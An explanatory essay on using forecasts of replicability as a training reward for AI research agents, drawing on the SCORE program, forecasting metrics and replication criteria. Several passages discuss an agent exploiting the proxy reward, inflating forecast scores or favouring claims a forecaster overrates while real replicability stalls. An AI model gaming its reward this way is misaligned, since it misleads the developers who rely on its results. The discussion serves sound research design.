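# Forecasts of replicability as a reward for AI research

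## The proposal and the terms it needs

Replicating a research finding means testing the same question again on new data. This directly checks whether the finding holds up, but it is slow and expensive, and most findings are never tested this way. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate in advance which findings would replicate. They can survey experts, run prediction markets, or use machine-learning models that analyze a paper's text and statistics. Each method produces a forecast, which is a probability that a particular finding would replicate. These forecasts were first used to help people who read and use research, but they might also serve as a reward for AI systems that do research.

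Suppose an AI system runs an online psychology experiment and reports that people with vivid mental imagery remember the angle of a line more precisely. The people training the system need a score for its work now, but testing the finding on a new sample takes about a year. Somebody has to design a replication, put the design through review, recruit participants and analyse the data.

Systems of this kind already exist. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that designed three psychology studies, collected data online from 288 participants and wrote the manuscripts. A study took 17 hours of processing on average and cost about $114, plus roughly $4,500 in payments to participants. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents Auto-Psych, a system that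 launches an experiment on a recruitment platform, revises its theories to fit the data and then designs the next experiment. The paper describes collecting new data as a major bottleneck in automated science.

A year is a rough figure for the wait. In laboratory biology it can be far longer. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives a median of 181 weeks, or about three and a half years, for the whole process in one large project. An online psychology replication could be much quicker, and the agent might even run it. But it would still roughly double the cost of participants, and careful replications tend to need more data than the originals. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared original studies with their replications across 157 papers and found a median sample of 206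 in the originals and 545 in the replications. In training, that cost would recur for every study the agent attempts.

### Paying the agent a forecast

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The system makes an attempt at a task, a number called the reward comes back, and the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Nobody has to show the system a correct answer. For a research agent, an AI system that proposes, runs and reports research, one attempt can be a whole study. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write the goal in its usual form. An agent with parameters θ produces an attempt τ, which receives a score r(τ) between 0 and 1, and training looks for the parameters that make the expected score as high as possible:

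J(θ) = E[r(τ)]

They use a common variant, group-relative policy optimization, in which the agent makes several attempts at the same question. The credit for each attempt is its score minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with positive credit more likely and attempts with negative credit less likely.

The proposal is to use a forecast as the reward r. The agent reports a claim, meaning one specific empirical result. A forecaster, which may be a person, a market or a model, gives the probability p that the claim would replicate, and r is set to p. If the forecaster gives a claim a probability of 0.8, the agent receives a reward of 0.8 immediately. Resolution, when a replication result settles the forecast, may come a year later or not at all.

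That makes the forecast a proxy reward, a score that stands in during training for the outcome people want. A reward based on the outcome itself would be 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Developers of research agents already use proxies. Yang and colleagues have a language model predict what would happen if the agent's code ran, and train on the predicted score instead of the real one. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained an agent called Faraday to replicate papers, with an automatic judge that uses a rubric to grade how well the agent repeated the work. Neither score is a forecast of replicability.

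A forecast could work as well as the replication result as a reward if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the claims that a calibrated forecaster puts at 0.7, about 70% would replicate. An agent that reports a hundred such claims receives 70 points from the forecasts immediately. If its developers had instead waited for a hundred replications and given one point for each success, it would have received about 70 points. On average, then, a calibrated forecast gives the same reward as the outcome, but earlier. However, a forecaster is calibrated only with respect to a particular pool of claims, and training changes the claims that the agent produces, so the forecaster may not stay calibrated.

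Useful forecasts also need discrimination, which is how well they separate claims that replicate from claims that do not. In DARPA's SCORE program, the main source of evidence on these forecasts, the base rate (the share of tested claims that replicated) was about half. A forecaster who answered 0.5 every time would have been close to calibrated there, but the forecasts would have been useless because they were the same for every claim.

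### Measuring a forecaster

Two numbers do most of the work in this field. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. For N claims with forecasts p₁ to p_N, and outcomes o that equal 1 for a claim that replicated and 0 for one that did not,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination alone. It is the chance that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen replicating claim above a randomly chosen non-replicating one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

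Suppose four claims came from one agent's four attempts at the same research question. The last two columns show the credit each attempt would receive in group-relative training, first if the reward were the forecast and then if it were the real outcome.

| Claim | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap | Credit from forecast | Credit from outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
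| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.70, so the Brier score is 0.70 / 4 = 0.175. To compute the AUC, we pair each claim that replicated with each that did not. A has a higher forecast than both C and D, while B has a higher forecast than D but a lower one than C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

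The one misordered pair affects training because the agent gets positive credit for claim C, which fails to replicate, and becomes slightly more likely to do that sort of study again. It gets no credit for claim B, which replicates.

If the forecaster answers 0.5 for every claim, each gap is 0.5 whether or not the claim replicates. Each squared gap is then 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.25 for any set of outcomes, which is why 0.25 is the usual mark to beat. The AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Every attempt also receives the group average reward, so all the credits are zero and the agent learns nothing.

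An error that is the same for every claim does no harm in this form of training. Adding 0.1 to each forecast in the table worsens the Brier score from 0.175 to 0.205, but it doesn't change the ranking. The training credits also stay the same, because the group average rises by 0.1 too. However, a forecaster who is too generous towards a particular kind of claim, such as claims with very large samples or very tidy write-ups, pushes the agent towards that kind.

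The Brier score has one more property that the proposal needs. If a claim's real chance of replicating is q and the forecaster answers p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q, and therefore does best by giving an honest probability. The agent's reward, however, is p itself, so it does best by raising p, whether or not q rises too.

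### What SCORE set out to do

Most of what researchers know about forecasting replications on a large scale comes from Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. Adam Russell, then a program manager at the agency, conceived it as what The New York Times (2026) called "a kind of credit score for science". The Department of Defense uses social and behavioral research in its planning, and many of those results had proved hard to repeat. According to DARPA's *SCORE*, the program's official summary, the program aimed to build automated tools that would assign "confidence scores" to individual claims, with explanations, at least as reliably as the best human experts. Alipourfard, Arendt and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Systematizing confidence in open research and evidence (SCORE)* that fast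 and accurate indicators would be useful because they could show where closer checking was worth the effort.

*Can machines determine the credibility of research claims?* (2019), by the nonprofit Center for Open Science, laid out the original plan in four parts. The center would assemble a database of about 30,000 claims. Experts would score about 3,000 of them, algorithms would score the same ones, and hundreds of researchers would replicate a sample to see whose scores were right. The center's three-year agreement for its share of the work could be worth $7.6 million or more. The database ended up smaller than planned. *Next Steps for the SCORE Project* (Errington and Tyner, 2022) reported that by 2022 the center had manually extracted 7,066 claims.

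Separate teams ran the parts, so the people making forecasts were not the people coordinating the tests. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) lists them:

- The Center for Open Science sampled the claims and coordinated the replications. It also coordinated the tests of reproducibility, which means getting the reported result again from the same data with the same analysis.
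- The Metascience Lab at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest coordinated the tests of robustness, which means getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses.
- Two teams collected human forecasts. The repliCATS project at the University of Melbourne used structured group discussion, and Replication Markets, under Charles Twardy at the company Amentum, ran prediction markets.
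- Three teams built machine forecasters: Synthetic Markets at Pennsylvania State University, where software bots did the trading, MACROSCORE at the University of Southern California, and A+ at TwoSix Technologies.

In all, 865 researchers took part. The claims came from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology and economics to psychology and sociology. The main results appeared in April 2026. About half of the papers tested replicated successfully. The best human methods predicted about three in four outcomes correctly, but none of the three machine methods was consistently effective. The machine methods predate the spread of large language models. Brian Nosek, director of the Center for Open Science, told Brown (2026), in *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust in Science*, that they used the leading techniques of 2019,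 such as knowledge graphs and parsing a paper's text.

Even a program this size could test only a small part of what it sampled. Tyner and colleagues had 1,500 papers eligible for replication. Teams started on 198 and finished 164, about one in 24 of the papers in the full sample. The forecasting team expected this from the start. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a plan to forecast around 3,000 claims when only about 100 replications with new data and 150 with existing data were coming, so the team needed ways to reward forecasters for claims that nobody would ever test. Anyone training a research agent on forecasts would face a similar shortage of replications.

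SCORE was built to help readers judge papers written by human researchers, not to train AI. Its scores were meant for people such as an official deciding how far to rely on a study, or a funder deciding what to check next. Every paper in the sample was published before the program started, so its authors may have written it to please journal editors and reviewers, but not to please SCORE's forecasters. A research agent, by contrast, would adapt to its forecaster at every step of training.

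### The argument in five premises

The case for using forecasts of replicability as a reward needs all of the following to be true, at least to a useful degree.

1. **Replication is an outcome worth rewarding.** A replicable claim can still be trivial, and it can be wrong about causes if the original study and the replication share a flaw. The premise is that an agent that produces more replicable claims is, on the whole, doing better research.
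2. **Forecasts track replication.** They have to discriminate between claims well enough that the credit usually goes to the right studies. Beating a constant 0.5 is the minimum.
3. **They also track it for research done by AI.** Forecasters have learned what weak human studies look like. An agent's studies may fail for other reasons and show other signs of it, or none.
4. **They still track it when developers train an agent against them.** The danger is overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the proxy reward while the real outcome stalls or gets worse. A forecaster can be accurate on every claim that exists today and fail on the claims that an agent learns to make because they score well.
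5. **Developers can correct the remaining error at a bearable cost.** The tool for this is the audit, a real replication of a claim that a forecaster has already scored. Audits bring back the expense that the forecasts were there to avoid, so the question is how few of them would do.

SCORE's data bear directly on the first two premises. Evidence for the other three has to come mostly from studies of AI-written research and from experiments in which developers trained a system on an imperfect reward. Enough audits could correct the forecasts if they become worse at predicting replication during training, but audits can't help if replication is itself the wrong target, because an audit is also a replication.

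## What a successful replication shows and what it leaves out

Whether replication is worth rewarding depends on what a successful replication shows about a claim. SCORE's teams tested published claims for reproducibility, robustness and replicability, and a claim can pass one of these tests and fail another.

### Three tests of published claims

Reproducibility is the least demanding test. If an analyst reruns the original analysis and gets different numbers, the cause may be a coding mistake, a transcription error or poor record keeping. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found them available for only 144. For 38 others, the team obtained source data and could try to rebuild the dataset. Analysts then tested 143 papers. A claim reproduced precisely if every statistic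 matched. It reproduced approximately if every statistic was within 15% of the published figure and p-values differed by no more than 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect.) About 54% of papers reproduced precisely and 74% at least approximately. According to the Center for Open Science, the share that reproduced at least approximately was 91% for papers with both data and code, and 38% for those where analysts had to reconstruct the data from public sources.

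Newer papers have similar problems. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes tests of 64 articles that the journal published in 2024 and 2025. Teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the original authors' final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data.

Even if the numbers match, they may depend on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently, such as how to treat missing values. Robustness tests examine this dependence. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, took one claim from each of 100 papers and had at least five analysts independently reanalyse the data for each claim. They measured effects in Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations. Only 34% of the reanalyses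 came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Conclusions matched more often, with 74% of reanalyses reaching the same one as the original paper, 24% finding no effect or being inconclusive, and 2% finding the opposite. The mean effect also fell from 0.73 in the original papers to 0.49 in the reanalyses, as the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026) reports in *Same Data, Divergent Results*.

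Unlike those two tests, which reuse the original sample, a replication can expose a fluke in that sample. Tyner and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers. Teams collected new data for 98 of the papers and, for the other 66, used existing data that the original study had not used. Reviewers checked each plan in advance. A replication counted as successful if its result was statistically significant (by convention, a p-value below 0.05) and had the same pattern as the original. By this criterion, 49% of papers and 55% of claims replicated. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect in the replication, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

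The effects in the replications were also much smaller. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some decline was predictable because the team selected only positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to get a positive result.

Rerunning an agent's code costs almost nothing compared with running a new study, but SCORE's data suggest that a cheap test like this would be a poor substitute for a replication. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between replicability, robustness and reproducibility. Even at 0.30, one measure accounts for only 9% of the variation in another. The figure for robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because the teams chose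 claims for robustness testing partly by whether those claims had reproduced. The rates for single fields are very uncertain, but education had the highest replication rate of any field (63%) and the lowest reproducibility rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and one of the highest reproducibility rates (70%).

The three measures were also only weakly related to other possible signs of credibility, with a median absolute correlation of 0.08. Human and machine forecasts of replication had a somewhat higher median correlation with the outcome, at 0.23.

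It seems sensible to make reproducibility a separate requirement. Developers can require an agent to submit its data and code with every claim. If the reported numbers can't be reproduced from the agent's own data, the claim should earn no reward, however likely the effect is to replicate.

### How a replication can give the wrong answer

Even a properly conducted replication can be wrong about a claim. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. In SCORE, the median power to detect an effect as large as the original paper reported was 99.6%. Power is lower for smaller effects, and in 80% of the papers where the team could compare effect sizes, the replication found a smaller effect than the original.

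In a replication with 545 participants, the median in SCORE, a true correlation of r gives a test statistic of around r × √545, with random variation that has a standard deviation of 1. The replication succeeds if the statistic exceeds 1.96. For a true correlation of 0.10, the expected value is 2.33 and the chance of exceeding 1.96 is about 0.64, so this real effect fails to replicate about a third of the time. If there is no effect, 5% of replications will be significant by chance and half of those will point in the original direction, so a false claim passes 2.5% of the time.

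Suppose an agent reports 400 claims. Half are real effects with a correlation of 0.10, and the other half are flukes.

| | Replicates | Fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 129 | 71 | 200 |
| No effect | 5 | 195 | 200 |

Only 5 of the 134 findings that replicate are false, but 71 of the 266 that fail are true, so in this example a success is much better evidence than a failure. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, find the same asymmetry in experimental economics. For a finding with a p-value of exactly 0.05, they estimate a 16% chance that the true effect is close to zero. A successful replication cuts that to 2%, while a failed one raises it only to 21%. They also estimate that such a finding has a one-in-four chance of replicating with the original sample size, and as little as a one-in-ten chance in the other fields they studied.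 Most of these findings would therefore fail to replicate, even though few have a true effect close to zero.

Over thousands of training attempts, bad luck in individual replications would average out, but the effect of statistical power would not. With 545 participants, a true claim earns an average reward of about 1.00 if the correlation is 0.25, 0.64 if it is 0.10 and 0.21 if it is 0.05, so training would steer the agent toward claims about larger correlations. That may be fine, since large effects often matter more, but it means that the reward is partly for effect size. The reward also depends on how large a sample the replicators can afford. Vu and Faridani estimate that the larger samples in three earlier replication projects raised success rates by 30–36% over what the original sample sizes would have given.

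### The choice of criterion

A hypothetical claim with the median values from SCORE has a correlation of 0.25 among 206 people in the original study and 0.10 among 545 in the replication. The replication result is significant in the same direction, with a p-value of about 0.02, so the claim replicated by the usual criterion. But the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with its data, runs from 0.02 to 0.18. The claim failed by another common criterion because the original estimate of 0.25 is outside that range.

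Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from the confidence-interval criterion in the example. The highest came from pooling the original study with its replication and testing the combined result. That criterion is generous because the original study counts towards its own confirmation.

More statistical work on the criteria may not solve this. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) examined such methods under the conditions in SCORE and found that, at typical sample sizes, none could reliably determine whether a replication had succeeded. One original study and one replication often don't contain enough information, and 259 of SCORE's 274 claims had only one replication. They also cite simulations by other researchers in which selective reporting in the original study, such as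 leaving out outcomes that didn't work, raised the false-positive rate of every criterion studied.

A reward can be graded rather than pass-or-fail. In *The Quantification of Replicability*, Alongi, Altoè and Parmigiani (2026) propose reporting the probability that an effect is larger than some threshold of practical relevance. Under the usual p < 0.05 criterion, two replications with nearly identical estimates can receive rewards of 1 and 0 because their p-values are 0.049 and 0.051. With a graded measure, they would receive nearly the same reward.

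The usual criterion also doesn't cover claims that there is no effect, and SCORE excluded them. An agent that ran a careful study and honestly reported finding no effect could never earn the reward. Developers could add a separate criterion for null results, but such results may be easy to replicate. Alongi and colleagues cite a project in preclinical cancer biology in which 80% of 15 null effects replicated, compared with 40% of 97 positive ones.

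People can disagree about whether a replication tests the same claim as the original study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why the original effect occurred, and the replicators may be wrong about that.

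### Four claims that the reward misprices

Suppose all these problems went away and every replication gave the right answer. The reward would still be wrong for some claims.

An agent could report that people remember a larger share of a five-word list than of a fifty-word list. This finding would replicate almost anywhere, so the agent would receive the maximum reward of 1. It should receive almost nothing, because nobody doubted the claim or will act differently after reading it.

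A finding can also replicate when the paper's claim about its cause is wrong. Say the agent analyzes a survey and reports that having more books at home makes children better readers. Parents with more education tend to own more books, and they may also help their children read in other ways. A second survey would show the same pattern whether or not the books help, so the agent again receives 1. It deserves some credit for finding the association but none for the causal claim. An experiment that gave books to randomly chosen families would test that claim better than another survey. More generally, Alongi and colleagues point out that two matching estimates may reflect the same real effect or the same error made twice. Even careful replication can preserve an error. SCORE's teams used original materials where they could, which makes for a fair test of the original result but also repeats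 any flaws in the questionnaire.

The reward for a true effect can also be too low. Suppose a reminder letter gets more people to pay their taxes in towns where they trust the tax office, and does nothing elsewhere. If one town in five is like that and the replicators pick a town at random, the average reward is only about 0.2, even with perfect power. A fair reward would depend on the agent's claim, with full credit for "letters work where people trust the tax office" but little for "letters work". Alongi and colleagues point out that a replication that fails because populations really differ is also informative. Developers could ask the agent to state where its claim applies and then test the claim there, but the agent would then have a reason to state its claims as narrowly as possible.

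The last case is an important claim that nobody can afford to repeat, for example that a preschool program raised its pupils' earnings thirty years later. If developers rewarded only completed replications, the agent would get no reward for this claim. We would want it to get a large one if the evidence was good, because governments might spend billions based on that evidence. A forecast has an advantage here because a forecaster can still give the claim a probability of, say, 0.6, but nobody will find out whether 0.6 was right. We also can't assume that forecasters who do well on cheap studies would do well on this one. SCORE replicated studies that were feasible to repeat, and Tyner and colleagues say it is easy to think of reasons why more expensive research might be more replicable, less replicable or about the same.

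### Would the agent only report safe findings?

One objection to the proposal is that it rewards dull research. If an agent's reward for a claim equals the probability that the claim is true, the agent does best by reporting claims that are almost certainly true. Bold hypotheses usually fail, so training would discourage them even where a rare success would be worth more than all the safe findings together.

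This is a good objection to using replicability as the entire reward, which few people would defend. Brian Nosek told Brown that replicability is only one part of credibility, and that SCORE focused on it as a practical place to start. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) lists other parts, including validated methods, control of bias and claims that don't go beyond the evidence. Importance is separate from credibility, since even a fully credible finding can be useless.

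Developers could combine the forecast p with a score v for how valuable the claim would be if true, and the reward depends a great deal on how they combine them. Here are four invented claims and the reward for each under four rules. The floor rule gives a reward of v if p is at least 0.5, and zero otherwise.

| Claim | p | v | p alone | Average of p and v | p × v | Floor at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
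| Obvious | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Solid | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Bold | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Wild | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0 |

Averaging probability and value rewards the wild claim more than the obvious one, although the wild claim is almost certainly false. Multiplying them is better because it gives the claim's expected value, so neither a high probability nor a high value earns much alone. But the result depends on the scale of v. If v could be 100 for a potential breakthrough, the wild claim would earn 3, more than any other claim. A floor on the probability prevents that, but it also leaves the bold claim with no reward, even though that claim may well be worth pursuing.

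All of these rules need a value for v, which replications can't provide. Developers could base v on surprise. Before the agent runs its study, a forecaster would estimate how likely the result is, and the agent would earn more for unexpected results that later replicate. The five-word list would then earn little. But many surprising facts are unimportant, and the preschool claim might be very important even if it surprised no one. Developers would probably need people or another model to judge importance, and that judgment would be a second proxy with its own errors.

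The right balance also depends on what the research is for. Tyner and colleagues note that nobody knows the optimal replication rate. In exploratory work, many false leads may be acceptable if they come with an occasional discovery, while findings that guide policy may need to be much more reliable. A floor of 0.3 might suit an agent that looks for new hypotheses, while a floor of 0.9 might suit an agent that advises a health ministry.

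## How well people forecast replications

A minimum forecast of 0.9 protects a health ministry only if most claims that forecasters put at 0.9 replicate. Researchers have compared human forecasts with replication results for roughly 200 findings, mostly in psychology and neighboring fields. The forecasts are usually more accurate than guessing, but it is less clear that they are much more accurate than predictions based only on the original p-value.

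The economist Robin Hanson proposed betting on science in the 1990s, in "Could gambling save science?". Almenberg and colleagues later tested such markets in the laboratory, according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. In 2012 and 2014, Anna Dreber and colleagues let researchers bet on real replications in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, an effort to repeat about 100 published studies. Their 2015 paper reported that market prices correctly predicted the outcome for 29 of 41 findings, or 71%.

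### Surveys, markets and structured discussion

The simplest method is a survey. Each participant reads about the finding and the planned replication, then estimates the probability that the replication will succeed. The organizers average the estimates. This gives specialists and guessers the same weight, so the guesses tend to pull the average toward 0.5. If three people have good reason to say 0.1 and three others guess 0.5, the average is 0.3.

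A prediction market gives more weight to people who are willing to bet on their opinions. Participants receive tokens and trade contracts that pay one token if the finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the chance of replication is 0.7 will want to buy at 0.5, and buying pushes the price up. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) treats the final price as the group's forecast, with caveats such as that the price can also depend on how much money the traders have and how much risk they will accept.

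A market on one obscure finding may have only a few dozen traders, so someone who wants to buy might not find a seller. The projects that Gordon and colleagues studied used an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. It sets prices by the logarithmic market scoring rule. The program counts the "yes" shares (y) and "no" shares (n) that it has sold so far and computes a cost function:

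C(y, n) = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of a "yes" share is

p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Suppose b is 100 and nobody has traded yet. The price is 0.50 and C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. A trader buys 50 "yes" shares, which raises C to 97.4, so the trade costs 28.1 tokens. The price moves to 0.62. If the finding replicates, the shares pay 50 tokens and the trader gains 21.9; otherwise the trader loses the 28.1.

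These gains and losses depend only on the prices before and after the trade. A trader who moves the price from p to p′ gains b × ln(p′/p) if the finding replicates and b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it fails. To get the highest expected gain, a trader should therefore trade until the price equals the probability they believe. In the example, someone who believes 0.62 should stop at 50 shares, because the next share would cost more than they expect it to pay.

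The organizers choose b. With b at 1,000, the same 50 shares would move the price only to about 0.51, so one careless trader does less damage, but correcting a wrong price takes much more money. A larger b can also cost the organizers more, because a market maker that starts at 0.50 can lose up to b × ln 2 on each claim, or 69.3 tokens when b is 100.

Traders in a market see prices but not necessarily anyone's reasons. The repliCATS project had people exchange both numbers and reasons, using a method called the IDEA protocol. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe its four steps:

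1. **Investigate.** Each member of a small group, typically four to seven people, reads the claim and the paper. They privately give a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of the chance that the claim would replicate, along with their reasons.
2. **Discuss.** The members see each other's estimates and reasons and can question them.
3. **Estimate.** Each member privately gives a new set of numbers.
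4. **Aggregate.** The organizers combine the new estimates with a formula.

Say five people start with best estimates of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, which average 0.62. One of them points out that the study had only 40 participants and a p-value of 0.04. In the next round they answer 0.35, 0.45, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65, and the average falls to 0.48. They never have to agree on a number, so nobody needs to give in to the most stubborn member.

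Individual judgments can be combined in ways other than a plain average. In *repliCATS-SCORE*, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) published the project's judgments on 4,000 claims, along with group scores from 38 formulas. Some formulas give more weight to people who offered a wider range of reasons or changed their minds. Another also uses the original paper's sample size and effect size.

### Forecasts for 103 findings

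Gordon and colleagues pooled the forecasts from four replication projects, with 7,850 trades and 7,380 survey answers. They counted a forecast as correct if it was at least 0.5 for a finding that replicated, or below 0.5 for one that did not. The "Same answer" column below shows how often someone would have been right by always guessing that project's more common outcome.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Same answer | Market | Survey |
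|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 63% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 51% | 73% | 66% |

Both methods did very well on the papers from *Science* and *Nature*, but in economics neither did better than giving the same answer every time. Accuracy also varied within a project. *Prediction Markets of Replicability*, a critical blog post, splits Dreber and colleagues' result into its two rounds of trading. Prices were right for 20 of 22 findings in the 2012 round but only 10 of 19 in the 2014 round. The author argues that their combined accuracy was not significantly better than predicting failure every time.

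People were too optimistic on average. The mean market price was 0.63 and the mean survey answer was 0.61, but only 49% of the findings replicated. This optimism may not matter much for training, because a uniform error doesn't change the credits.

A more serious problem is that forecasts of success were less reliable than forecasts of failure. Only 3 of the 31 findings with a final price below 0.5 replicated, while about a third of those priced at 0.5 or above failed. Gordon and colleagues suggest that some of these failures may be false negatives, because two of the projects had limited power to detect effects smaller than the original ones. Even so, such forecasts would be better for screening out bad studies than for choosing between promising ones. Training would move an agent towards claims with high forecasts, where these forecasters made most of their mistakes.

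### Whether markets beat surveys

The seven-point difference in accuracy between markets and surveys is not statistically significant. Gordon and colleagues did find that markets had a significantly lower mean absolute error (the average distance between forecast and outcome), at 0.384 compared with 0.423 for surveys. However, forecasters can lower their expected error on this measure by exaggerating. If a claim has a 0.7 chance of replicating, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected error of 0.30. Market prices were more extreme than survey averages, so they had an advantage on this measure whether or not the traders knew more.

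The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. We can estimate it from the averages, standard deviations and correlations in the paper, because it equals

(difference in means)² + variance of forecasts + variance of outcomes − 2 × covariance

The Brier score is about 0.192 for the markets (0.14² + 0.21² + 0.50² − 2 × 0.581 × 0.21 × 0.50) and about 0.205 for the surveys. Both are better than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 50%, though not by a wide margin.

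Most of the gap in accuracy between markets and surveys comes from how extreme the forecasts were. The correlation with outcomes was almost the same, at 0.581 for market prices and 0.564 for survey averages. If we shifted and stretched each set of forecasts to fit these outcomes as well as possible, both Brier scores would be about 0.17. This overstates how well the correction works, because we would be fitting and testing it on the same findings, but it suggests that a survey with a simple correction would be nearly as accurate as a market.

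*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods again on classic findings in social psychology and decision making. Of the 28 findings, 16 replicated. Markets and surveys each predicted 18 outcomes correctly, only two more than predicting success every time would have. Market prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.69). Survey forecasts had a correlation of 0.26, and the interval included zero.

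As in earlier studies, the market had a lower absolute error than the survey (0.40 against 0.46), but their Brier scores of 0.22 and 0.24 were too close to separate with so few findings. A constant forecast of 0.57, the share of findings that replicated, would have had a Brier score of 0.245. Both comparisons between the market and the survey call for caution because participants answered the survey before they traded. Chandrashekar and colleagues note that this order may have improved the survey answers, perhaps because people expected to bet on the same questions later.

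### The test in SCORE

SCORE applied these methods on a much larger scale. Replication Markets ran ten rounds of about 300 claims, each with a week of surveys and two weeks of trading. In repliCATS, 550 people assessed 3,000 claims over 18 months. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) then compared the forecasts with replication results. The teams had made forecasts for 3,000 papers, but the comparison used only 37 high-power replications.

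| | Median AUC (range) | Median accuracy (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) | 73% (68–76%) |
| repliCATS | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) | 68% (59–78%) |

The ranges seem to show how much the result depended on which of a team's scores the researchers used. They are not confidence intervals. Developers would have to choose the formula for an agent's reward in advance, so the median is a better guide than the top of the range.

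The uncertainty from having so few replications is larger. With 37 claims, 73% is 27 correct answers and 68% is 25, so the apparent lead of Replication Markets is only two claims. A 95% confidence interval for 27 out of 37 runs from about 57% to 85%. If about half of the claims replicated, the interval for an AUC of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.60 to 0.92. The forecasts could therefore be excellent or only modestly better than guessing.

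Other accounts give slightly different numbers. The press release from the Center for Open Science reports best results of 76% for repliCATS and 78% for Replication Markets. The upper ends of the accuracy ranges are the same two figures with the groups reversed, so the release probably swapped them. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time across 132 replications. The 132 may include replications that Mody and colleagues left out of their high-power set, but the accuracy figures in the table are based on 37 replications.

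An earlier trial of the repliCATS method had much better results. Fraser and colleagues describe five groups of five people who assessed 25 claims at a psychology conference in 2019. Their combined forecasts were 84% accurate, with an AUC of 0.94. But the claims came from earlier replication projects with public results, and Fraser and colleagues expected that some participants already knew the answers. Most of the claims were also in the participants' own field. The SCORE results are a better estimate of how the method would do on unfamiliar claims.

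*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports a median correlation of 0.23 between forecasts and outcomes. This median combines human and machine forecasts, whose correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. The human forecasts' AUC of 0.76 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.45, near the top of that range, if half of the claims replicate and the forecasts for each half follow a bell curve with the same spread.

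An agent could probably learn from forecasts with an AUC of 0.76, though more slowly than from perfect rewards, as long as the errors didn't favor a particular kind of study.

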